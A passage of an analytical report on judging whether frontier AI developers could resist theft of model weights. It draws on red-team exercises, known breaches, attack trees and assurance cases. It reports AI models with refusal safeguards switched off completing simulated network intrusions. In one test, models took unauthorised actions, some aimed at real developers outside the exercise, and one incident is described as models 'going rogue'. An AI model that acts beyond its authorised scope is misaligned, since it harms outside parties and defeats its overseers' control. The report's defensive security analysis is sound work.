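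From that server, the team reached shared storage holding hundreds of users' personal folders. There it found 61 private login keys and a file containing a readable password. Two of the accounts it gained had full control over hundreds of servers. Within a week, the team had hidden itself on four Linux machines. About two weeks after getting in, it took over a domain controller, which manages logins for the Windows network, and could then move to nearly any Windows machine. CISA writes that its red teams reach this point in most of their exercises.

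The defenders did better on the Linux network. CISA had told the operator about the vulnerable server as soon as the team used it, because a real attacker could have got in the same way. The defenders took the website off the internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw, so the exercise could continue.

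These interventions make the result harder to interpret. CISA's warning prompted the defenders to start searching, so their success on Linux probably overstates how well they would have done against a real intruder. But they later had to stand down, so the attacking team's further progress makes them look somewhat less capable than they were.

The defenders missed the team's activity on the Windows network because they weren't watching for unusual account use. They also didn't properly monitor traffic from the internet-facing part of the network to the internal part. Some older machines had no endpoint protection, and the team stayed on them undetected for the whole exercise.

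In the second phase, the team carried out 13 conspicuous actions to see how the operator would react. In the action most relevant to weight theft, the team tried to send one gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside computer. A filter on outgoing traffic probably blocked the first attempt, but the team then split the data into 100-megabyte blocks and got all of it out. The defenders took hours to cut off the machine involved. A terabyte of weights would need 10,000 such blocks, so a limit on the total sent over a day or a week would be much more likely to stop a thief than a limit on each transfer.

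The exercise also showed why retesting is useful. When the team created new administrator accounts, nobody reacted because the relevant alert was switched off. The operator turned it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared.

### Where testers fall short of a state

CISA's team opened a dashboard for monitoring the operator's industrial equipment but went no further with it, partly because time was running out. The team never found a route to the equipment itself, but a state could have kept looking for another year.

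CISA (2024) describes its SILENTSHIELD assessments, in which its red team imitates a state's hackers over a long period without giving notice. During one against a civilian federal agency in early 2023, the agency's staff failed to notice the team for about five months.

The law and the contract also limit what testers can attack. Testers usually can't target a supplier that hasn't agreed or an employee's home computer, but a real attacker could target either. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer.

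Safety rules limit which attacks testers can try. A developer won't let testers risk crashing a training run that costs millions of dollars, or install altered firmware on accelerators in use. Testers can try these attacks on spare machines, but the spares may lack some of the connections and mistakes that an attacker would find in the live cluster.

Few commercial testers have a stock of zero-days, and using one in an exercise could reveal it. The control group can instead give the testers control of a machine, as if they had used a zero-day against it, and see whether the remaining defences contain them. This tests what happens after a break-in, but not whether the defenders would have noticed the break-in itself.

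### What is public about tests at AI developers

OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was working with SpecterOps, an American security company, on continuing simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. Under its policy at the time of its ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic expected to use independent expert red teams periodically. These are signs that the companies take such testing seriously, but neither appears to have published where the testers started, whether they tried to take weights, or how far they got.

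The most specific public claim about the result of a simulated attack is still the former OpenAI researcher's unconfirmed account, so outsiders can't tell whether any red team has copied a marker file or real weights from a leading developer.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about publishing details. CISA could describe its exercise in detail because readers can't identify the operator. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so anonymity would protect any one of them much less.

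### AI models as attackers

Skilled people need days or weeks to attack a large network, so companies can't afford to test often. AI models can now do some of this work alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well they do it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Help Net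 Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

These results show that attacks on weak networks now take much less human effort, but they reveal little about attacks on well-defended ones. AISI says that its experts built the vulnerabilities into these ranges and that each attack started with access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and a model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms.

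AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The run counts for Zero Energy in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

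| Range | Defences | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with no defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, with no defenders | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak, with no defenders | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with automated endpoint protection but no security staff | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with automated endpoint protection but no security staff | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault) |
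| Zero Energy | Strong, with automated endpoint protection but no security staff | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, a figure that may refer to its fastest run.

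### How far Zero Energy resembles a defended AI cluster

Zero Energy is the closest public test to an AI-run attack on a frontier developer. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, but they didn't have to find a huge file and get it out unnoticed, as someone stealing weights would. Developers mostly train models on Linux machines, and they rely heavily on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include.

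The models also had several advantages. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and some Windows protections were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, although they still had no login. Most importantly, no security staff were watching. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

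AISI nevertheless calls the results a floor because it expects the models' true abilities to be higher. That seems reasonable for finding and exploiting flaws, since bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, but it is less convincing for stealth, which the range barely tested.

AISI has also tried models on a real, defended system. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for flaws in a test copy of its cloud research platform. They found several real ones, including a previously unknown flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. On a developer's network, a similar flaw could let a thief pose as someone with access to the weights. But the staff directed the models and wanted them to succeed, so the exercise is better evidence that AI can find flaws than that it can exploit them unnoticed.

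Even with these limits, the results suggest that companies should test their networks after every major change instead of waiting for an annual exercise. At $168 a run, a weekly attack on a copy of a network like Zero Energy would cost less than $9,000 a year. Testing a developer's real network would cost more because it is much larger, but the developer could still afford to test that often.

The assessor should also reconsider which attackers could succeed. RAND's experts scored criminal groups in 2024, before any model could finish attacks like these, so some of those scores are probably too low now. Safeguards on commercial models still hinder criminals, but models that anyone can download have fewer effective restrictions. In tests of cyber skills up to February 2026, AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best ones by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025.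 AISI cautions that downloadable models may take longer to match the more recent jumps.

AI testers also need stricter rules of engagement than human testers do. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts on two ranges and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and targeted real software developers outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both models were running without their usual filters. Human testers who read the rules will normally stay within them, but a company that lets an AI model attack its network should also put technical barriers around the permitted systems and have someone watching who can stop the run.

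## What known thefts and breaches reveal

Real attackers ignore the contracts and laws that testers have to respect. Past thefts and breaches show which routes these attackers have taken to AI companies' secrets, at least in the cases that someone discovered.

As of late November 2026, no government, court or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Insiders have told Gladstone that such thefts happen, but without details that outsiders could check. The confirmed thefts and breaches involve design documents, source code, emails, business records, and older or less capable models.

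### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files totaled about 220 gigabytes, which would take about five hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Meta has not publicly identified the leaker.

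In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French developer Mistral offered only through its API. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from.

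Neither leaker appears to have needed to hack anything, because both developers had given copies of the weights to outsiders. An assessor who inspected only the developers' own clusters would have missed this weakness. Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files, which a spy would have kept private.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The hacker who read OpenAI's internal discussions in early 2023 took details about GPT-4, according to the November 2026 Reuters report on employees' warnings. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both statements could be true if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

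OpenAI executives told employees about the intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. The company has not published how the hacker got in, who noticed or how long it took. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right, but a company can't check it against intelligence agencies' records.

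### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential information about the chips, networks and software of its AI supercomputers. The US Department of Justice charged him in 2024 with stealing more than 500 files. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the evidence at trial included more than 2,000 pages. Accounts of the case don't mention model weights.

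Ding uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. While he was in China promoting his own start-up, an intern used Ding's identity card to make him appear to be in the office, prosecutors said, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The door log alone would have shown him coming to work as usual, but comparing it with his travel or login locations could have exposed the trick.

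According to the indictment, Google noticed further uploads by Ding in early December 2023, and he told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which he had made about 19 months before.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the verdict in August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than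 a year in prison.

Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions don't restore the espionage verdict, because the government can impose them without convincing a jury. The case is good evidence that an employee could remove secrets from Google unnoticed for a long time, but it is no longer a proven case of theft for a state.

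### State hackers inside Microsoft

The two best-documented state intrusions at a cloud provider were at Microsoft, which then supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key. Online services use such keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so someone with the key can forge tokens and pose as other users without their passwords.

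In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reported that hackers had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired by 2021. A separate flaw let tokens signed with that key open business and government accounts too.

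The State Department's security staff found the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began, using detailed logs they had paid Microsoft extra for and an alert they had written to flag unusual access to mail. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key, but it corrected that explanation only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

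In a separate attack in November 2023, Russian intelligence hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that did not have two-factor authentication. They read senior executives' emails until Microsoft discovered them about seven weeks later, in January 2024. They then used what they had learned to access some of Microsoft's source code.

Nobody has publicly linked either group to stolen weights. But the signing key shows how an attacker can get past a well-kept list of authorised users by passing as one of them. A month's delay would also matter more for weights than for email, because removing the hackers still protected later emails, while a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a day.

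### Break-ins and an alleged bugging in 2026

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they got in within 72 hours, starting with a malicious image on a public developer forum, and spent less than $3,000 on AI tools. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain model weights, according to the Reuters report on employees' warnings.

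In October the start-up Cathedral announced that it had broken into Anthropic. It entered through flaws in other companies' business software and read meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers spent several days trying and failing before its AI agents succeeded in under 12 hours. Anthropic says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that Cathedral did not reach weights or source code.

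Both sides have an interest in how people read this case. Cathedral sells AI-based security, so an alarming report is good advertising, while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, considered them significant and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

The alleged bugging of OpenAI's executive conference room went unnoticed for about two days. The recorder appeared around 28 September, according to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, and the company's own team found it on 30 September during a sweep for listening devices. The room had no camera. The company then installed one, which filmed the engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

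In *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, Forlini (2026) calls the accused employee's return a continued breakdown in security, because OpenAI said it had restricted his access. But OpenAI was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting its investigation, and may have preferred to watch him. The company says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or removed weights.

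The complaint doesn't accuse Alfozan of spying for a state. *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (The Straits Times) reports prosecutors' claims that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he may have wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer looks forward to defending the case.

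The evidence fits Infobae's argument that intruders get in through the ordinary business side of these companies. Infobae goes too far, though, in suggesting that vault-like security around the models stopped them in the three incidents. None of the published accounts describes anyone trying to take the weights, so the incidents did not test how well the companies protect them.

In 2026 several developers also found that test systems they had believed to be isolated were not. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the best-known failure, which happened at OpenAI. Outside investigators were later allowed to examine it.

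### Breaches at suppliers

Criminals came closer to model files at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a financially motivated group stole billing information and login secrets. In the second, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

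The intruders also reached some partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. The files they reached may well have included weights, but the report doesn't name the models or their owners. If a frontier developer gives a supplier access to its weights, an assessor has to examine that supplier and any cloud company it rents machines from.

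A supplier that holds no models can also lose a developer's data. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an intruder at Mixpanel, its web analytics provider, had taken names and email addresses of OpenAI API users. Such a list is useful for phishing, which could begin a larger attack.

### Copying a model through its answers

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese AI firms had copied abilities from leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, or training one model on another's answers.

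Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts it considered fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It accused three other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 accounts in an earlier campaign. An Anthropic manager told Fox News in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the copying had helped those developers substantially, but the company could not measure by how much.

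Distillation can transfer valuable abilities, but the copier never receives the original weights and still has to train its own model. Reports of distillation don't show that anyone can get files out of a cluster. Such reports are common partly because the copier has to send every question through the developer's API, where the developer can count them.

### How the known routes compare with expert ratings

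| Case | Route | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee's own access | About 19 months | Google |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copies given to researchers | Link appeared about a week after release | The public |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2023 (China-linked) | Stolen signing key | About a month for the emails; unknown for the key | State Department |
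| Microsoft, 2023–24 (Russian) | Guessed password | About seven weeks | Microsoft |
| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Unknown for the copying; days after publication | Users |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' accounts | Not published | The researchers told OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (alleged) | Employee with a recorder | About two days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Other companies' software | Partly noticed before Cathedral's report | Anthropic and Cathedral |
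| Fireworks, October 2026 | Stolen credentials; cloud provider | Not published | Fireworks found the first; not published for the second |

RAND's experts considered most of these routes (stolen credentials, insiders, suppliers and poorly guarded extra copies) feasible for criminals as well as states. Some overlap is to be expected, because RAND chose most of its attack vectors on the basis of real cases. But the incidents since 2024 are new evidence that these routes work against AI companies in particular.

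No case in the table involves tampered hardware, signals leaking from equipment or a stranger breaking into a data center. Experts disagreed most about attacks like these, and the public cases don't help settle the disagreement. Attackers may rarely use these methods because easier ones work, or they may use them successfully without leaving evidence.

A developer that spent its whole security budget on passwords and business software would probably stop many of the attacks in the table, but a state blocked from those routes could switch to one that has never appeared in a public case.

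### Why a successful theft may never become public

The cases became public in ways a careful spy would avoid. Leakers posted the weights online, researchers disclosed their findings because they wanted credit or customers, prosecutors brought charges, and Fireworks had to warn its customers. If a state copied weights and ran the model on its own machines, outsiders would have no similar reason to notice.

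Case records are a poor guide to how often different attackers succeed, because some attackers' intrusions are more likely to become public than others'. Suppose criminals and states each carry out 20 successful intrusions, and 90% of the criminal intrusions become public but only 5% of the state ones do. The record would then contain 18 criminal intrusions and one state intrusion.

The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened, though it isn't evidence that one has. If states had stolen weights three times, and each theft had an independent 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 73% chance that none had become public.

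Companies that discover a theft may not have to announce it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to tell the AI Office about serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, but the office doesn't have to publish the reports. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose cyber incidents that would matter to investors, and this rule will apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they go public.

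IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments share information about near misses as well as successful attacks. Near misses would be particularly useful to an assessor, because they can reveal which route a state tried and which defence stopped it. Victims also risk less by reporting a failed attack than a successful one.

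## How the findings are combined into one judgement

An assessment may produce a hundred findings from audits, supplier records, interviews and tests. Most look minor on their own, such as a former contractor's login that still works or an encrypted backup on a badly guarded disk. The assessor must then work out whether a thief could combine some of them to copy the weights, and which repair would do most to prevent that.

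### Drawing an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, in this case a usable copy of the weights. The branches below it are alternative routes, and the attacker needs only one to work. Each route divides into steps that must all succeed. A thief who comes in over the network, for example, has to obtain a login, reach a machine that holds the weights, read them unencrypted, and send the file out before anyone cuts the connection.

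The assessor estimates a route's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have worked. If the four network steps have chances of 90%, 70%, 80% and 60%, the route's chance is about 30%.

The table shows how four such routes combine in a hypothetical cluster, using invented numbers. The calculation is valid only if the attacker tries every route and the result on one does not affect the others.

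| Route | As found | After better network security | After a cap on outgoing data instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Supplier | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Insider | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Physical entry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| At least one succeeds | 69% | 58% | 18% |

In the cluster as found, the chance that all four routes fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 31%, so the attacker has a 69% chance of success. Reducing the attacker's chance of success by the network route from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers the total only to 58%. Closing that route completely would still leave the attacker a 56% chance through the other three.

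The last column shows the result if the developer caps outgoing data in hardware and the cap makes the final step ten times less likely to succeed on the three routes that use the network connection. The fourth route, in which an intruder carries disks out of the building, stays the same. The total falls to 18%, even though the developer has done nothing about passwords, suppliers or bribery. An assessor should therefore look for steps that several routes share before recommending a repair to one route.

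Nobody can estimate the inputs this precisely. If each 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the total for the cluster as found could be anywhere from 34% to 89%. The comparison between repairs is more reliable than the total, because the cap is a better repair than the network programme throughout that range.

### How one finding opens another

Real routes are not independent, so with the same four chances the true total could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. It would be 30% if one hidden condition, such as an inattentive monitoring team, decided the outcome on every route, so that they tended to work or fail together. It would be 100% if each route worked only when the others failed, so one was always open. Real clusters are probably closer to the lower case, which suggests that 69% is too high.

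But a tree with separate branches also omits paths that cross between them, which makes 69% too low. An assessor might reasonably rate a leaked encryption key and a badly guarded encrypted backup as minor findings, but an attacker who exploits both has the weights. For each finding, the assessor should ask what it gives an attacker and which steps elsewhere in the tree require it.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a version of this problem inside the accelerators. In a "composition attack", the attacker chains together operations that the hardware permits individually, and the sequence sends out data that no single operation would release. An auditor who checked a list of permitted operations would find nothing wrong. Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators can't prevent this attack. They suggest hardware that checks the sequence of tasks, or a restricted set of programs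 that staff have verified both individually and in combination.

Attackers also try another route when one fails. Cathedral tried Anthropic's own software before it turned to other companies' business tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's coverage. If the test had ended after the direct attacks, the result would have looked good for Anthropic. But a failed attempt can also help defenders by alerting them before the next one.

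### What failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a cluster 20 times and never get the weights. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The assessor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 14%. The true rate may be far lower, but 20 failures can't show that. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit.

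A 14% chance offers the developer little reassurance, because an attacker with those odds on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

AI models make that many attempts affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's hardest simulation had a median cost of $168, and at that price 299 runs would cost about $50,000. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and one model tends to repeat the same approaches, so its 299 runs might count as far fewer independent attempts. The attempts must also test the same system. If the developer changes its defences after the tenth attempt, the first ten can't be combined with the later ones.

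The limit applies only to attackers like the testers, so 20 failures by a good commercial team provide almost no evidence about an OC5 operation. The developer also can't use 19 failed attacks to offset one that succeeded. After repairing the flaw, it has to restart the count.

### Setting out the argument as a security case

Engineers in safety-critical industries often have to justify a claim that no single test can establish, so they write an assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains how the writer divides a main claim into narrower and narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a code review. The standard ISO 21434 requires carmakers to present cybersecurity arguments for road vehicles.

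A developer might claim that no OC4 operation lasting up to a year could copy more than 5% of a particular model's weights. The table shows what part of its case could look like.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows where every copy is | A search of all storage; checkpoint records | A researcher may have an unrecorded copy |
| Nobody can send the weights out quickly | The measured speed of every exit | The list of exits may be incomplete |
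| Nobody can carry the weights out | Covert entry tests; records of removable media | The guards may have been unusually alert |
| Staff would stop a slow theft in time | Timed exercises with a marker file | A state may be stealthier than the testers |
| No supplier can defeat all these defences | Tracing of parts; boundary devices from separate makers | One altered unit could escape inspection |

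Writing down the doubts lets a reviewer attack the weakest part of the argument first. If the reviewer finds an unlisted route by which the weights could leave, everyone can see which claim has failed. The developer must then repair the defence or make a weaker claim, perhaps one that covers only OC3 attackers.

The assurance case format doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a literature review, cites an earlier survey which found that engineers mostly judged safety evidence qualitatively. A qualitative judgement is probably right for weight theft, since a calculated probability would hide how many of its inputs were guesses.

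A case can also become a formality. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared and approved it had already assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer that has never detected a theft could easily make the same mistake. The reviewer should therefore be someone whose job is to find flaws in the argument and who doesn't report to the person who wrote it.

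A written claim would also have narrowed the dispute over Cathedral's test. Cathedral concluded that there was a serious gap between new attack capabilities and the systems protecting vulnerable American technology. Anthropic replied that the start-up had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also said Cathedral had not disclosed everything it had done, which broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, under which outsiders are paid to report flaws. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. According to TechRadar, a senior Trump administration official took the result as a sign that "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". In a security case, the break-in would refute a claim that outsiders couldn't reach Anthropic's business systems, but it wouldn't test a claim about the weights.

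Public estimates of the labs' security usually lack this structure. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and firmly reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and said that none of this was public. Thiergart's task force works with the labs' security staff, so the estimate is worth taking seriously, but a listener can't tell which weaknesses keep a lab at SL2 or what evidence would change the estimate.

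### Who can judge the evidence

Harris and Harris argue that only the intelligence agencies, with industry's help, can judge the threat from states, because hostile states almost certainly have highly classified methods that companies have never heard of. The argument extends beyond signal leaks. A former military security specialist told them that AI accelerators could not be considered secure against a state "unless the NSA or CIA is involved in designing them".

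The agencies probably do know more about how states attack, but judging a cluster also requires knowing about it, and Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Officials can also be wrong about what industry can do. In December 2024 the US Department of Energy told the brothers that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at one site within the next couple of years. People installing gas turbines told them that three to five gigawatts was possible. The brothers guess that the department had considered only low-carbon power, an assumption that outsiders could have challenged if the department had stated it.

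Secret and redacted findings do not face that kind of challenge. The agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they use undisclosed software flaws for their own spying. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. An agency that advised a developer might therefore know of a weakness and say nothing.

Several proposals would give some outsiders full access and everyone else a summary. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, propose a reserve of security-cleared experts whom the government could call up in a crisis. They also suggest that the NSA extend its voluntary industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres, and that the government accredit independent organisations to audit developers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, suggests faster clearances for key industry staff. Cleared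 experts could compare a developer's defences with classified methods, but a sceptical public would still have to trust their conclusion.

Another approach is to place evaluators inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, recommends independent examiners modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It points out that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens, whereas outside researchers usually examine an AI developer only after something has gone wrong. An examiner on site could see a manager postpone a repair, which a visitor would probably miss. Examiners who spend years beside the same colleagues may grow reluctant to criticise them, so it would make sense to rotate the examiners and have someone other than the developer pay them.

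Anthropic (2026) has adopted a form of the published summary. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. The report explains how the company's threat models, its models' capabilities and its safeguards fit together, so it somewhat resembles a security case. In certain circumstances, outside reviewers must see the report with few or no redactions and publish their criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic's models did not yet require such reviews, though the company was piloting them.

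This arrangement lets outsiders learn whether a qualified reader found the hidden passages convincing. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers and describes them as experts in AI safety research, and such experts may not know how an intelligence service recruits a technician. To judge the risk of weight theft, the panel would need at least one member who has planned or investigated such recruitment operations.

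### Publishing without helping the attacker

A completed attack tree is a set of directions for stealing the weights. The people who described the cheapest attacks to Harris and Harris asked them not to name the components or techniques, so the brothers left those out and offered further information on request. The developer also has to guard its own copy. According to the former researcher, OpenAI staff recorded a serious flaw on Slack. The hacker who broke into the company in 2023 read Slack channels open to all staff. Nobody has said that the hacker saw a list of flaws, but the possibility is a good reason to store test results as securely as the weights.

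Secrecy can also protect managers from embarrassment. A developer could reasonably withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw, then publish them once testers have confirmed the repair, unless the same flaw exists elsewhere. In the meantime, it could disclose each test's scope and result, along with how many serious flaws remained unrepaired after 90 days. This would let outsiders see whether the developer was making repairs promptly, without showing a thief where the flaws are.

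### When to test again, and what it costs

An assessment describes one configuration on one date. The attack tree helps the developer decide which parts to repeat after a change. New server firmware, for example, affects the supplier branch and every network path through those servers, but does not require another test of the fence. Changes outside the company can also make the defences inadequate, even when nothing at the site is different. A more valuable model may attract an OC5 operation where its predecessor attracted only routine spying.

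Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and real employees' credentials. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. These exercises would produce evidence about much stronger attackers than any commercial test can. But elite teams are scarce and the exercises would take them away from other work, so developers would still need routine tests of their own. One of Anthropic's published goals is to develop largely automated red-teaming that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined.

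Testing costs little compared with building a facility that could pass. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings will also be needed, though a coordinated effort could make some improvements fairly quickly. Rosen and Covino recommend setting up a small secure site for running finished models, to find out what advanced measures cost and whether they are practical.

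### Is SL5 attainable?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, and some specialists doubt anyone can solve it. A former Mossad operative told Harris and Harris that even people who understood cybersecurity and had read RAND's report underestimated how hard SL5 would be to achieve. Another former operative said current clusters were "not even close to being close", and knew of no ultra-secure project as large that needed so much specialised equipment so quickly.

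One practical reason for this pessimism is that a model can't run unless its weights are readable somewhere, so the developer can't lock them away as it could a backup. Another is that strict isolation slows everyone's work, so a company under pressure may adopt a weaker substitute and persuade itself that it is just as secure.

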